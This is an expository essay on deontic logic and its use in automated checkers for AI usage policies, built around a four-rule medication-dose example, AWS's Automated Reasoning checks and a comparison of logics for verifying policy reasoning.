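# Norms without truth values and machine-checkable AI policies

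## What a rule says, and why it may be neither true nor false

A usage policy for an AI system is a written set of rules about what the system must, must not and may do. The company that builds or deploys the system usually writes the policy, which may cover medical advice, personal data, or the tools that an AI agent can use without asking. Human reviewers can judge answers against the policy, but they are too slow for a system that produces millions of answers a day, so engineers build checkers. A checker is a program that takes the policy in some form and a proposed or finished action, and returns a verdict.

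Many tools for automatic reasoning come from logic, which developed around statements that are true or false. Rules fit this framework awkwardly. "The door is closed" is true or false depending on the door, but "Close the door" is neither. Philosophers have argued since the 1930s over whether a logic of such sentences is possible, and the dispute continues in deontic logic, the formal study of obligation, permission and prohibition. It matters for policy checkers because a program may derive conclusions from a policy by a method designed to preserve truth from premises to conclusion. If the policy's rules are not true, somebody has to explain what the method preserves instead.

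### A policy in four rules

Suppose that a company runs a general-purpose assistant and adopts four rules about medicines:

- R1: The assistant must not state an individual medication dose.
- R2: An answer that states a dose must carry a safety warning.
- R3: An answer that states no dose must carry no dosing warning.
- R4: The assistant may state a dose to a verified clinician.

Let *d* stand for "the answer states a dose", *w* for "the answer carries a warning" and *v* for "the user is a verified clinician". Then R1 requires not-*d*, R2 requires *w* if *d*, R3 requires not-*w* if not-*d*, and R4 permits *d* if *v*. R1 exists because a wrong dose can hurt someone, and R2 because a warning may limit the damage if an answer states a dose anyway. R3 exists because people who see a dosing warning on an answer about pharmacy opening hours learn to skip warnings. R4 exists because clinicians need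 doses for their work.

R2 makes this small policy a good test. For an ordinary user, it applies only once the assistant has broken R1, so it is a contrary-to-duty rule, a rule about what to do after a breach of another rule. Logicians have worked on rule sets of this shape for decades. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, retell a version about a dog: there ought to be no dog, if there is a dog there should be a sign, if there is no dog there should be no sign, and there is a dog. Replacing the dog with the dose and the sign with the warning gives R1 to R3. If R4 is read as an exception to R1, then R2 applies for a verified clinician without any breach. Most people would read R4 that way, although the wording of R1 allows for no exceptions.

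R1, R2 and R3 are obligations, if one counts a prohibition as an obligation to refrain. R4 is a permission. *Norms, Normative Utterances, and Normative Propositions* (Hilpinen, 2006) describes an obligation as narrowing the range of acceptable options and a permission as widening it. So no answer can break R4. An assistant that refuses to tell a cardiologist a dose may be unhelpful, but it has violated nothing in the policy.

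R4 also depends on a rule that the policy lacks, one that defines who counts as a verified clinician, perhaps any user whose licence number matches an entry in a public register. That would be a constitutive rule, which usually has the form "X counts as Y in context C". *Deontic Logic* (Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from traffic law, where cars count as vehicles. *Constitutive Rules*, by the philosopher John Searle, describes the contrast he made famous between regulative rules, which govern behaviour that exists anyway, and constitutive rules, which make new forms of behaviour possible. People would give each other medical advice without R1, but nobody could be a *verified* clinician without some rule about verification.

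Pigozzi and van der Torre argue that a constitutive rule is not a statement of fact, even though it orders nothing. Their example is the legal definition of theft, which a judge needs before applying the rule on punishing theft. Lawyers hold the definition true because the law stipulates it, not because it reports how people use the word, and in that sense it has no more truth value than a command.

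### Norms and statements about norms

"Do not state a dose" is a norm. Someone with authority issues it to direct what the assistant does. "The policy forbids stating a dose" is a norm-proposition, a statement about which norms exist. It is true of the policy above and would become false if the company deleted R1. "This answer stated a dose" is a compliance statement. It reports conduct that a norm covers, and anyone can check it against the transcript.

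Only the norm is supposed to lack a truth value. People can respect or flout a norm, and they can judge it by other norms, as when someone criticises a law on moral grounds. But Makinson and van der Torre (2007) say in *What is Input/Output Logic?* that it makes no sense to call a norm true or false. They add that philosophers widely accept this distinction between norms and statements that can be true or false, but formal work in deontic logic often ignores it.

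The distinction is easy to miss in English because the same sentence can state a norm or describe one. Hilpinen gives the example "Motor vehicles must use the right-hand side of a road". A legislature uses this sentence to direct drivers, while a travel guide uses it to tell tourists about a country's traffic rules and can be wrong. Likewise, "The assistant must not state a dose" is a norm in the company's policy file and a norm-proposition in a help-centre article about the policy. Logical notation does not remove the ambiguity by itself. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded modern deontic logic in 1951. In *Deontic Logic*, a chapter of his *Norm and Action* (1963), he considered using separate symbols for the two uses but kept one set of formulas with two readings. A line in a checker's rule file can also be read both ways.

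The difference between a norm and a norm-proposition matters when a rule contains the word "not". According to von Wright's chapter, "You ought not to open the window" can be a prohibition on opening the window, a permission to leave it closed, or the information that nobody has ordered the hearer to open it. The first two are norms and the third is a norm-proposition. Likewise, negating R2's requirement of a warning might forbid a warning, allow the assistant to omit one, or state that no rule requires one. A programmer who types a negation sign has to pick one of these meanings without a prompt from the tool.

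### Jørgensen's dilemma

The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen stated the problem about truth in a paper of 1937–38. It runs in four steps:

1. A conclusion follows from premises if and only if it cannot be false when the premises are true.
2. So premises and conclusions must be sentences that can be true or false.
3. Imperatives cannot be true or false.
4. So no imperative can follow from anything, and nothing can follow from an imperative.

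Each step looks harmless, yet Jørgensen also had examples like this one, which Hilpinen quotes:

> Love your neighbor as yourself!
> Love yourself!
> (Therefore:) Love your neighbor!

A person who accepts both premises but not the conclusion seems to have made the same sort of reasoning mistake as they would in an ordinary syllogism. Applying a policy routinely requires such reasoning. For example, "State no dose in any answer; this reply is an answer; so state no dose in this reply" has an imperative premise and an imperative conclusion, and a checker that could not make that inference would be useless.

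The legal philosopher Alf Ross named the puzzle "Jørgensen's dilemma" in 1941. Goranko (2020) states it as a choice between defining logical consequence by truth, which rules out deontic logic, and keeping deontic logic, which means giving up an assumption that the logical positivists of Jørgensen's day considered fundamental to logic.

### Four replies

Some philosophers accepted the conclusion that there is no logic of norms. *Is There a Logic of Norms?* (von Wright 1991) lists among them the early logical positivists and, in his later years, the legal theorist Hans Kelsen. If they are right, the neighbour argument needs some other explanation. Von Wright, who held this view himself for a time in the 1980s, explained it in terms of rationality. Someone who issues clashing orders, on his account, has been irrational but has not strictly contradicted himself.

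A second reply applies logic to true or false statements that correspond to norms, instead of to the norms themselves. Jørgensen tried this in two versions, which Hilpinen distinguishes. In one, "Risto, close the door!" corresponds to "Risto closes the door", and one command follows from another when the first command's description follows from the second's. Applied to the policy, this version replaces norms with compliance statements. It works tolerably well for R1 but not for R4, because a permission has no compliance statement. In the other version, the command corresponds to the statement that somebody is commanding Risto to close the door, which is a norm-proposition. Broersen and colleagues describe the logic of norm-propositions as the mainstream approach in deontic logic.

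The main difficulty with this approach is that norms can conflict even when the norm-propositions describing them are all true. Suppose the company's legal team adds a rule that every answer about medicines must carry a warning, and its design team adds a rule that none may. The two norms conflict, but the norm-propositions "the policy requires a warning" and "the policy requires that there be no warning" are both true. Hilpinen reports this objection from Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, who argued that a legislator can issue incompatible norms, so we cannot infer from "the system requires *p*" that the system does not also require not-*p*. Standard deontic logic allows that inference. Von Wright, who thought he had coined the term "norm-proposition", came to see this mismatch as a weakness of the approach, but he still took the approach seriously in *¿Lógica sin verdad?* (2016), the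 Spanish translation of an essay he wrote before 1990.

The third reply is that consequence does not have to rest on truth. Alchourrón and Martino presented a version of it at a conference on AI and law, in *A Sketch of Logic Without Truth* (1989). They took consequence as a basic, undefined notion. The word "ought" then gets its whole meaning from the rules for introducing it into a derivation and removing it, much as "and" does in some textbooks. Zuleta (2006), in *Lógica deóntica y verdad*, objected that the calculus's rules for "ought" are not real introduction rules and that Alchourrón and Martino had not derived standard deontic logic, though they claimed to. Zuleta's third objection, which I think would worry an engineer most, is that nothing in the calculus settles how its formulas relate to the norms people actually state.

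Other writers still define valid inference, but with another property in place of truth. Vranas (2011), in *New Foundations for Imperative Logic II*, offers two such properties, being obeyed and being binding. You obey "Surrender!" if you surrender, and the command is binding if you have a reason to surrender. An argument made of imperatives can then be valid in the sense that anyone who obeys the premises must obey the conclusion, or in the sense that the conclusion must be binding if the premises are. An argument can plausibly be valid in the first sense but not the second. Suppose the assistant has good reason to state a dose and add a warning. Anyone who obeys "State the dose and add a warning" has obeyed "State the dose", but a reason for giving the two together need not be a reason for giving a bare dose. So a builder who takes this approach still has to choose which property the checker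 should preserve.

Von Wright eventually came to this view too. In *¿Lógica sin verdad?* he explains that one thing follows from another if anyone who accepts the second must, to be consistent, also accept the first. People accept and reject norms just as they do statements, so the explanation covers both. He remarks that this brought him back, after more than three decades, to what he had naively believed at the start.

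The fourth reply is that norms are true or false after all. Some natural-law theorists hold this, and von Wright found their position too simple to be plausible. Hilpinen defends a subtler version. On his view, the content of "Risto, close the door!" is the proposition that Risto is required to close the door, and the command makes that proposition true if the speaker has the authority to give it. Likewise, when the company publishes R1, it makes it true, relative to this policy, that the assistant must not state a dose. The help-centre article later reports the same truth, and a single logic covers both the rule and the report. Conflicting rules are awkward for this view too. If issuing a rule is enough to make its content true, then the legal and design teams have together made it true both that a warning must appear and that it must not.

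Zuleta goes further and calls the dilemma a pseudoproblem. Zuleta argues that a foundation for deontic logic requires only some admissible interpretation that assigns truth values to norms, and that the usual semantics of standard deontic logic already supplies one. That is enough for the mathematics, but it leaves open whether a policy's authors would accept the resulting inferences, which is the harder question for a checker.

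### Three jobs for a checker

How much of this a builder has to worry about depends on what the checker is for.

The program may block actions in advance. In that case, it sits between the assistant and the user, or between an AI agent and its tools, and allows or stops each action. It needs values for *d*, *w* and *v* before anyone sees the answer, and its output is a decision, which is neither true nor false. A builder can write much of such a program without taking a view on Jørgensen's dilemma. For example, the program can stop every draft that contains a dose unless the user is a verified clinician, and stop every draft whose warning is missing or out of place.

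It may audit afterwards. The answers have gone out, and the program goes through the log for breaches. If R4 is an exception to R1, the possible findings are these:

| Answer | Ordinary user | Verified clinician |
|---|---|---|
| No dose, no warning | No breach | No breach |
| No dose, warning | Breaks R3 | Breaks R3 |
| Dose, warning | Breaks R1 | No breach |
| Dose, no warning | Breaks R1 and R2 | Breaks R2 |

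Every entry is either true or false of a given answer, so ordinary logic works well here. For ordinary users, an auditor will also want to distinguish between the last two rows, because giving a dose with a warning is a less serious failure than giving one without. A checker that returns only "compliant" or "not compliant" can't show this difference.

The checker may instead answer questions about the policy itself. For example, may the assistant tell a verified nurse the dose of a painkiller? If it has already told an ordinary user the dose, does the policy call for a warning or for no warning? Could two rules ever make compliance impossible? The answers are norm-propositions, and many of them don't appear in the policy's text, so the program has to derive them. The choice among the replies to Jørgensen matters here because it determines what "follows from the policy" means.

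Engineers and logicians can make a policy like this one checkable in several ways. They can translate the rules into statements that are true or false and give them to a program that reasons about them. They can treat the rules as a generator that takes in facts and produces obligations, without counting any rule as true; input/output logic formalizes this approach. Specialists in law and computing have built encodings for statutes, with their definitions and exceptions, and software engineers write rules as code that returns "allow" or "deny" for each request. Engineers can also leave the policy in English and have a language model judge each answer against it.

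## Policies as statements that are true or false

The most direct way to make a policy checkable is to write it as a set of statements that are true or false and give them to a program built for such statements. An engineer who does this can still accept that R1 is a norm and grant Jørgensen's point about commands, because the checker handles only compliance statements and norm-propositions, which have truth values.

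The approach also lets the builder use decades of existing work on solvers. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical formulas can all be true together. An, Bayless and colleagues give an example in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Admission to an invented park costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and tax adds 10%. Visitors may pay part of the price in credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value, but a senior who uses credits gets only 25% off. A chatbot tells a senior with $35.40 that this is too little for a low-season visit. Two Claude models from 2025 agreed with the chatbot, because the ordinary price comes to $35.75 and they assumed that a smaller discount could only raise it. The solver found that using $15 of credits, bought for $9, brings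 the total down to $35.34. Newer models might well find this too, but a solver searches all the cases and returns a counterexample that anyone can check by hand.

Solvers can also handle some statements about obligations. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) defines a small deontic logic and proves that reasoning in it reduces to ordinary propositional logic. The logic treats "a warning is obligatory" as a separate statement with its own truth value, which logic alone does not connect to "there is a warning". R2 then becomes the statement "a warning is obligatory given a dose". By a general principle, when such a statement and its condition are both true, the warning is obligatory. A standard solver can therefore derive the obligation to warn when an answer contains a dose.

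A simpler way to write R2 is "if the answer states a dose, then a warning is obligatory", using the ordinary "if" of propositional logic. Engesser and Ciabattoni reject this because such a conditional is true whenever its condition is false. For an answer about pharmacy opening hours, "if it states a dose, a warning is obligatory" and "if it states a dose, a warning is forbidden" would both be true. This causes no problem in an audit, because nothing follows from either conditional until an answer states a dose. But it gives silly results when someone asks which conditional rules the policy contains.

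### Philosophers who think that rules can be true

Some philosophers would not accept Jørgensen's point. According to Dowell's *Deontic Modal Expressions* (2025), the dominant view in linguistics treats "must" and "may" as ways of talking about sets of possibilities, so sentences containing them are true or false like any others. The context supplies the circumstances to hold fixed and a standard for ranking the remaining possibilities, such as morality, the law of some place or the rules of a club. "Must" means "in all of the highest-ranked possibilities" and "may" means "in at least one of them". If the standard is the company's policy, "The assistant must not state a dose to this user" is true when the assistant states no dose in any of the possibilities that conform best to the policy. The same sentence could be false if the standard is a hospital's protocol.

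This account explains how "He must be in his office by now" can be either a guess or a complaint about missed office hours. "Must" means the same thing in both cases, but the context supplies different circumstances and a different standard. Dowell adds that evidence from several languages supports the account, and that its simplicity fits the early age at which children learn words like "must".

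This view also easily handles sentences that mix facts and norms, such as "Either this user is not a clinician or the assistant may state the dose". If both halves can be true, "or" works as usual. Expressivists hold that the second half does not represent how the world is, so they have to explain what state of mind the whole sentence expresses. Dowell reports that the philosopher Mark Schroeder considers such mixed sentences the hardest version of the Frege–Geach problem for expressivism. Almost every useful policy rule mixes facts and norms. R2 joins a fact about the answer to a duty, and anyone who says that duties have no truth value must explain how the two combine.

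Volpe (1999), in *A Minimalist Solution to Jørgensen's Dilemma*, argues that norms can be true, using fewer assumptions about meaning. He starts from Paul Horwich's view that our notion of truth amounts to accepting every sentence of the form "The proposition that *p* is true if and only if *p*". On this view, anyone who accepts that the assistant must not state a dose can also accept that it is *true* that the assistant must not state a dose. This doesn't require a "world of norms" for the rule to correspond to, and arguments about norms preserve truth in the same sense as other arguments. Hilpinen reaches the same conclusion with a different argument.

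Volpe's argument removes an objection to a logic of norms but doesn't establish which logic is right. Someone who wants to know whether R1 and R4 together permit a certain answer still needs an account of "must" and "may". The linguists' account is one option, but its details are disputed, partly because of a case in which ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts and nobody knows which. Blocking the shaft they are in saves all ten, blocking the other kills all ten, and blocking neither kills one. Most people judge that the rescuers ought to block neither, even though everyone knows that this isn't the best available act. So what one ought to do can depend on what one knows, and some philosophers argue that the standard account can't accommodate this. A policy writer can avoid the issue by putting the evidence into the rule, as R4 does by specifying a *verified* clinician.

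### Standard deontic logic

Logicians turned much the same picture into a formal system long before linguists took it up. Standard deontic logic adds one symbol, O, to propositional logic, with O*p* for "it is obligatory that *p*". "It is forbidden that *p*" is short for O(not-*p*), and "it is permitted that *p*", written P*p*, is short for not-O(not-*p*). Logicians also call the system KD, after its two characteristic axioms:

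- K: if O(if *p* then *q*) and O*p*, then O*q*.
- D: if O*p*, then P*p*.

There is also a rule that makes every logical truth obligatory, which sounds odd but rarely matters in practice.

The usual interpretation uses possible worlds. Each world is paired with one or more worlds in which everyone meets all the obligations that hold in the first. *Deontic Logic*, an encyclopedia entry, calls these worlds acceptable. Many logicians call them ideal, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* caution that this name can mislead. A world can be free of violations without being ideal in any other way. O*p* is true if *p* holds in all of the acceptable worlds, and P*p* is true if *p* holds in at least one.

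Axiom D says that whatever is obligatory is permitted. It follows from the requirement that there is always at least one ideal world. If *p* and not-*p* were both obligatory, both would hold in every ideal world, including the one that has to exist, but no world can contain a contradiction. So if *p* is obligatory, not-*p* is not obligatory, which is what P*p* means. For the medicines policy, D allows a program to infer from R1 that the assistant may leave the dose out. But D also makes a policy with directly conflicting obligations a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.

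KD handles R1 well. For an ordinary user, R1 becomes O(not-*d*), which is true if the assistant states no dose in any ideal world. If the assistant does state one, *d* is true in the actual world and O(not-*d*) is still true. The two don't conflict because the actual world is not one of the ideal ones, so the program can represent both a rule and its breach. R2 is harder because the obvious ways of writing a contrary-to-duty rule in KD go wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes this difficulty, which logicians call Chisholm's paradox.

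Another problem arises even for unconditional rules. In 1941 the Danish philosopher Alf Ross pointed out that an obligation to post a letter seems to bring with it an obligation to post the letter or burn it. In KD, if you ought to post the letter, you post it in every ideal world. "You post it or burn it" is then also true in every ideal world, and hence obligatory. Dowell uses the name Inheritance for the principle that if one thing entails another and the first ought to be so, the second ought to be so too. If an answer has to carry a warning, Inheritance implies that it has to carry a warning or an advertisement.

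Whether this matters depends on what the program does with the result. The inference does no harm in an audit, because an answer with an advertisement and no warning still violates the original obligation. But "you ought to post the letter or burn it" suggests two ways to comply, and a planning program that looked for the easiest way to satisfy each derived obligation would count burning the letter as one of them. Many semanticists think that examples like this call for changes to the standard account of "ought". Engesser and Ciabattoni block the inference by not allowing obligations to contain "or", but as a result they cannot express some real rules.

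Permissions have a similar problem, also due to Ross. Suppose the company tells verified clinicians they may ask for a typical dose or a maximum dose. A clinician would conclude that she may ask for either one. KD doesn't support that conclusion, because a permission for "*p* or *q*" requires only one ideal world in which one of the two is true. Adding the missing inference as an axiom would be much worse, because any policy that permitted one thing would then permit everything. By Inheritance, a permission for *p* yields a permission for "*p* or *q*", for any *q*, and the axiom would then yield a permission for *q*.

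### Raising a flag for each breach

A logic can offer most of what KD does without a special symbol for obligation. In the 1950s the logicians Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger independently defined obligation using necessity and one extra statement. Anderson's statement, *s*, means that someone has violated a norm, although he first read it as meaning that someone was liable to a sanction. O*p* then means "necessarily, if not-*p*, then *s*". The only axiom about *s* is that it is not necessary, which means that full compliance is possible.

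Axiom D follows from this definition. If *p* and not-*p* were both obligatory, then *s* would follow from not-*p* and also from *p*. One of the two always holds, so *s* would be necessary, and the axiom that *s* is not necessary rules that out. The rest of standard deontic logic follows too, including the inference behind Ross's letter.

For a policy checker it is useful to have a separate flag for each rule:

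- If *d* and not-*v*, then breach of R1.
- If *d* and not-*w*, then breach of R2.
- If not-*d* and *w*, then breach of R3.

Without the exception for clinicians, the first line would be just "*d* implies breach of R1". R4, a permission, has no flag and appears only as the condition not-*v*. For an ordinary user, a dose raises one flag if it comes with a warning and two if it doesn't.

The three lines state when a flag is raised but not when it isn't, so they never establish that an answer complies. A solver can still treat a harmless answer as a breach of R1. The builder has to add the converse, that R1 is breached *only if* the answer states a dose and the user is not a verified clinician. The values of *d*, *w* and *v* then determine all three flags. A program can also check whether an act is permitted by testing whether it is possible with no flags raised. For a verified clinician, a dose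 with a warning passes this test.

*Deontic Logic* questions whether the definition explains what an obligation is. If *s* means that someone has failed in an obligation, the explanation is circular, and if it means liability to punishment, it leaves out obligations that nobody has the right to enforce. The circularity is acceptable for engineering purposes, but a more practical limitation is that a solver treats a breach as a fact no better or worse than its absence. Somebody still has to decide whether a raised flag blocks the answer, sends it to a reviewer or goes into a monthly report. R1 directs the assistant's behaviour through that decision, since the formulas only describe when R1 has been broken.

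### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

The best-documented commercial product of this kind is Automated Reasoning checks, from Amazon Web Services (AWS). It is part of Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards for applications built on language models, and became generally available in August 2025. A customer uploads a document such as a staff handbook. Language models turn the document into variables and rules, and later translate each question and answer into the same variables. An SMT solver then checks these translations against the rules.

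The rules are in SMT-LIB, a standard notation for solvers that puts the operator first, so that "if x, then y" becomes `(=> x y)`. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this rule about parental leave:

`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

Suppose that an employee writes that she works full-time, has been there for 18 months and would like to know whether she can take parental leave. The chatbot says yes. The translation step divides this exchange into premises, which are the facts to assume, and claims, which are the statements to test. Here the premises are `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 18`, and the claim is `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`. The solver then looks for a verdict. An and colleagues define the four main ones by what follows from what:

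| Verdict | Condition | Parental-leave example |
|---|---|---|
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises contradict the rules | The rules forbid negative tenure, and the user reports minus three months |
| INVALID | The rules and premises together imply that the claim is false | Full-time, 18 months, "You are not eligible" |
| VALID | The rules and premises together imply the claim | Full-time, 18 months, "You are eligible" |
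| SATISFIABLE | The claim is consistent with the rules and premises but does not follow | Full-time, tenure unknown, "You are eligible" |

To test for VALID, a solver can add the denial of the claim to the rules and premises. If they cannot all be true together, the claim follows. For SATISFIABLE, the product returns one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false, which often shows what the answer left out. The check for IMPOSSIBLE has to come first, because if the premises contradict the rules, every claim and its denial follow from them, and a verdict of VALID would be uninformative. Some other verdicts are for failures before this stage, such as text that the models could not translate or translated in conflicting ways.

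IMPOSSIBLE can also indicate a fault in the policy. An and colleagues formalized an airline's refund policy that first denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and later lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to board. The automatic translation turned both passages into unqualified rules. A question from a passenger who had been refused boarding then produced IMPOSSIBLE, because one rule made her eligible and the other ineligible.

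### Why R1 must not become an axiom

`(not statesDose)` is the wrong translation of R1 into this notation, although it looks like the English. AWS calls a rule without an "if" a bare assertion, and the solver treats it as an axiom, something true in every case. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* calls bare assertions the most common anti-pattern, or recurring design fault, in these policies and the most damaging, because they make whole categories of input return IMPOSSIBLE. They are appropriate for facts like "an account balance is never negative". R1 is not such a fact, because the assistant can state a dose, which is why the company wrote the rule.

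Suppose the assistant has told an ordinary user a dose, and an auditor submits the case with `statesDose = true` among the premises. The premise contradicts the axiom, so the verdict is IMPOSSIBLE. The auditor wanted a verdict that the answer broke a rule, but IMPOSSIBLE means that no such answer can exist. If the auditor puts the dose among the claims instead, the verdict is INVALID, which means it is false that the answer states a dose, even though the transcript contains one. R2 also never applies, because it covers only answers that state a dose, and under the axiom there are none.

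AWS's main advice is to write rules in if-then form, which is enough for rules about eligibility but not for duties. R2 written as `(=> statesDose hasWarning)` is in if-then form, but it is still an assertion that every answer with a dose has a warning. It makes an answer with a dose and no warning impossible, just as the bare version of R1 made any dose impossible. Whether a rule does this depends on what comes after the arrow. In AWS's example about loans, a large loan implies `requiresCosigner`, which records a requirement. If it implied instead that the loan *has* a co-signer, the rule would make a large loan without one impossible.

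The breach flag repairs R1 in the same way:

```
(=> (and statesDose (not isVerifiedClinician)) breachR1)
(=> (or (not statesDose) isVerifiedClinician) (not breachR1))
```

The premises can now include the facts that the answer states a dose and that the user is not a verified clinician, without contradiction. The claim `breachR1` is then VALID and its denial INVALID. If the premises don't specify whether the user is a verified clinician, both claims are SATISFIABLE, and the two scenarios differ in the value of `isVerifiedClinician`, so the auditor knows what to look up. R2 and R3 need two lines each. With all six lines, every answer is still possible, because the rules constrain only the flags and leave *d*, *w* and *v* free.

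The exception for clinicians has to be inside the rule. According to AWS, all rules in a policy apply simultaneously and none can be given priority over another, so a customer can't enter R1 and R4 separately and specify that R4 overrides R1. This is a small inconvenience with four rules, but in a long policy, each new exception means finding and rewriting every rule it affects.

### Describing the policy correctly and obeying it

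The repaired rules would let a customer use Automated Reasoning checks as an audit tool, but AWS designed the product mainly for another purpose. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, that purpose is to find factually incorrect statements in a model's answers by proving that they contradict the policy. The product tests the claims an answer makes, and an answer can describe a policy accurately while breaking it.

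An ordinary user might ask the assistant for the dose of a painkiller. The reply "I can only tell doses to verified clinicians" states the policy correctly and complies with it. The reply "I can only tell doses to verified clinicians, but between us, it's two tablets" states the policy just as correctly but breaks R1. A third reply just gives the dose. It makes no claim about what the policy allows, so a check on such claims has nothing to test. To catch the second and third replies, someone has to describe the reply itself ("this answer states a dose, and the user is not a verified clinician") and submit the claim that it breaches no rule. The assistant is unlikely to volunteer that claim.

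In AWS's examples, the two questions nearly coincide. If an airline's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she is due a refund, the harm comes from the false statement about the refund policy, so checking accuracy also checks conduct. This may be why AWS, in announcing the product, could promise to validate both the accuracy and the "policy compliance" of outputs. The difference between accuracy and conduct matters for usage policies like the one about medicines, which mostly restrict what an assistant does.

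A VALID verdict establishes accuracy only for what the policy's variables capture. AWS gives the example of a student who says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the claim may pass. The product returns findings but doesn't block anything itself, and the customer's application determines what happens next.

### What the 99% figure measures

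In August 2025, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". The launch post, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), repeated the number without defining it. The closest published measurement came three months later, when *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper by An and colleagues, reported more than 99% "soundness". An and colleagues define soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals, so unlike accuracy in the usual sense, it counts only wrong approvals as errors.

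They tested the product on 563 question-answer pairs. According to the source documents, 377 of the answers were correct and 186 were not. They made most of the incorrect answers by altering correct ones, for example by removing a condition or negating the answer. Nobody had reviewed the automatically translated policies. They ran each pair through the product three times, for 1,689 decisions. The table also includes results for a hypothetical checker that rejects every answer, calculated from the same totals.

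| Checker | Wrong approvals (of 558) | Right approvals (of 1,131) | Soundness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 10 | 169 | 99.4% | 42.4% |
| Three model judges, unanimous | 30 | 366 | 98.2% | 52.9% |
| One model judge, extended thinking | 49 | 622 | 97.1% | 67.0% |
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 33.0% |

The product rarely approved a wrong answer, but it failed to approve about 85% of the right ones. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, and they report the share of correct answers approved alongside it. They argue that a wrong approval in a bank or a hospital does much more harm than a needless rejection, and that a rejected answer can go back to the model with the solver's feedback. In a test on policies from six businesses, three rounds of such revision raised the share of answers judged VALID from 9% to 46%. This is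 a reasonable way to run a help desk for mortgage rules, but a customer could wrongly take "99% accuracy" to mean that 99 in 100 verdicts are right.

If the rules and the premises are right, the solver's verdict is right, so the errors come from the rules or the premises. An and colleagues say that soundness depends heavily on the quality of the formal policy, and AWS has since worked on improving policy quality in the product. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026) introduced tools that revise a policy until it passes the customer's tests.

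### An experiment on the choice of logic

Automated Reasoning checks uses classical logic with arithmetic, and any notion of obligation has to come from the customer's variables. A builder could instead choose a logic with obligation built in. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino compared the two options in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (January 2026), using 103 short cases that they wrote or adapted. Of these, 47 are about bioethics and the rest are about classical logic, common sense, default assumptions, and obligation and necessity. Each case has premises, a conclusion and an explanation of how one leads to the other. In one, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple treatment that would save his life. The conclusion is that you ought to treat him, and the explanation is that a refusal made without mental competence is not an autonomous decision.

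A language model translated each case into formulas, and the proof assistant Isabelle tried to prove the conclusion from the premises and the explanation. When the proof failed, the model was told which step had failed and rewrote the explanation, up to three times. Farjami and colleagues ran this procedure with two models that are now old, GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model, and with four logics. These were first-order logic (the classical logic of "all" and "some"), KD, and two logics of conditional obligation designed partly for contrary-to-duty rules.

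KD did best with both models. With GPT-4o, it led to a proof in 77.67% of cases (80 of 103), against 39.81% for first-order logic. With DeepSeek, the figures were 76.70% and 42.72%. KD also needed fewer rewrites on average and took a little over half as long per successful case. This is probably because KD has obligation built in, so it supplies steps that the model would otherwise have to spell out. For example, "You are obliged to submit the assignment, so you are permitted to" takes one application of axiom D in KD, while first-order logic needs an added premise.

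KD did not always do best. First-order logic did best on the commonsense cases, and in the case of the feverish patient, only one of the four logics, a conditional one, led to a proof. That logic could express "the refusal is a reason not to treat" as a conditional obligation, while the translations into KD and first-order logic hid the connection between reasons and duties inside a single symbol.

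For someone choosing a logic for a policy checker, the experiment's main weakness is that it measures success by counting proofs found, so a logic isn't penalised for proving too much. KD would prove that you ought to post the letter or burn it, and a proof like that would count in its favour. A checker also has to avoid drawing conclusions that a policy doesn't support, and the success rates don't measure that. The first-order condition also didn't use breach flags. It represented the cases as events and their participants, with "is a reason for" as a predicate, so the result provides little evidence about how Anderson's encoding would have done.

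The experiment shows that one can choose a deontic logic and still use mature tools. Farjami and colleagues defined O as "true in every acceptable world" inside the classical higher-order logic that Isabelle already uses. They could then use Isabelle's ordinary proof tools, without a special prover for KD.

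## Policies as generators that turn conditions into obligations

The encodings described so far turn rules, or reports of their breach, into formulas that a solver treats as true or false. Input/output logic instead represents a rule as a pair of a condition and an output, not as a formula, and a policy as a set of these pairs. A program applies the policy to the facts of a case and collects the resulting obligations.

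David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced the approach in *Input/Output Logics* (2000). Makinson had explained the motive in a 1999 paper, which van der Torre and Hansen (2008) quote in *A Fundamental Problem of Deontic Logic*. He wanted to know "how deontic logic is possible on a positivistic philosophy of norms", meaning one where norms have no truth values. He complained that logicians routinely applied "and", "or" and "not" to norms as though norms were statements.

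In Makinson and van der Torre's alternative, whoever wrote the policy supplies the pairs of conditions and obligations, and logical operations don't apply to these pairs as they would to formulas. Logic only prepares the input, unpacks the output and, if needed, coordinates the two. Makinson and van der Torre compare it to a "secretarial assistant".

### Running a case through the rules

For an ordinary user, R1 to R3 become three pairs, where ⊤ stands for any statement that is always true:

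- R1: (⊤, not-*d*)
- R2: (*d*, *w*)
- R3: (not-*d*, not-*w*)

R4 is a permission, so it doesn't belong in a set of pairs that produce obligations. If *G* is the set of these three pairs and *A* is the set of known facts about a case, the simplest way to get obligations is what Makinson and van der Torre call simple-minded output:

out1(*G*, *A*) = Cn(*G*(Cn(*A*)))

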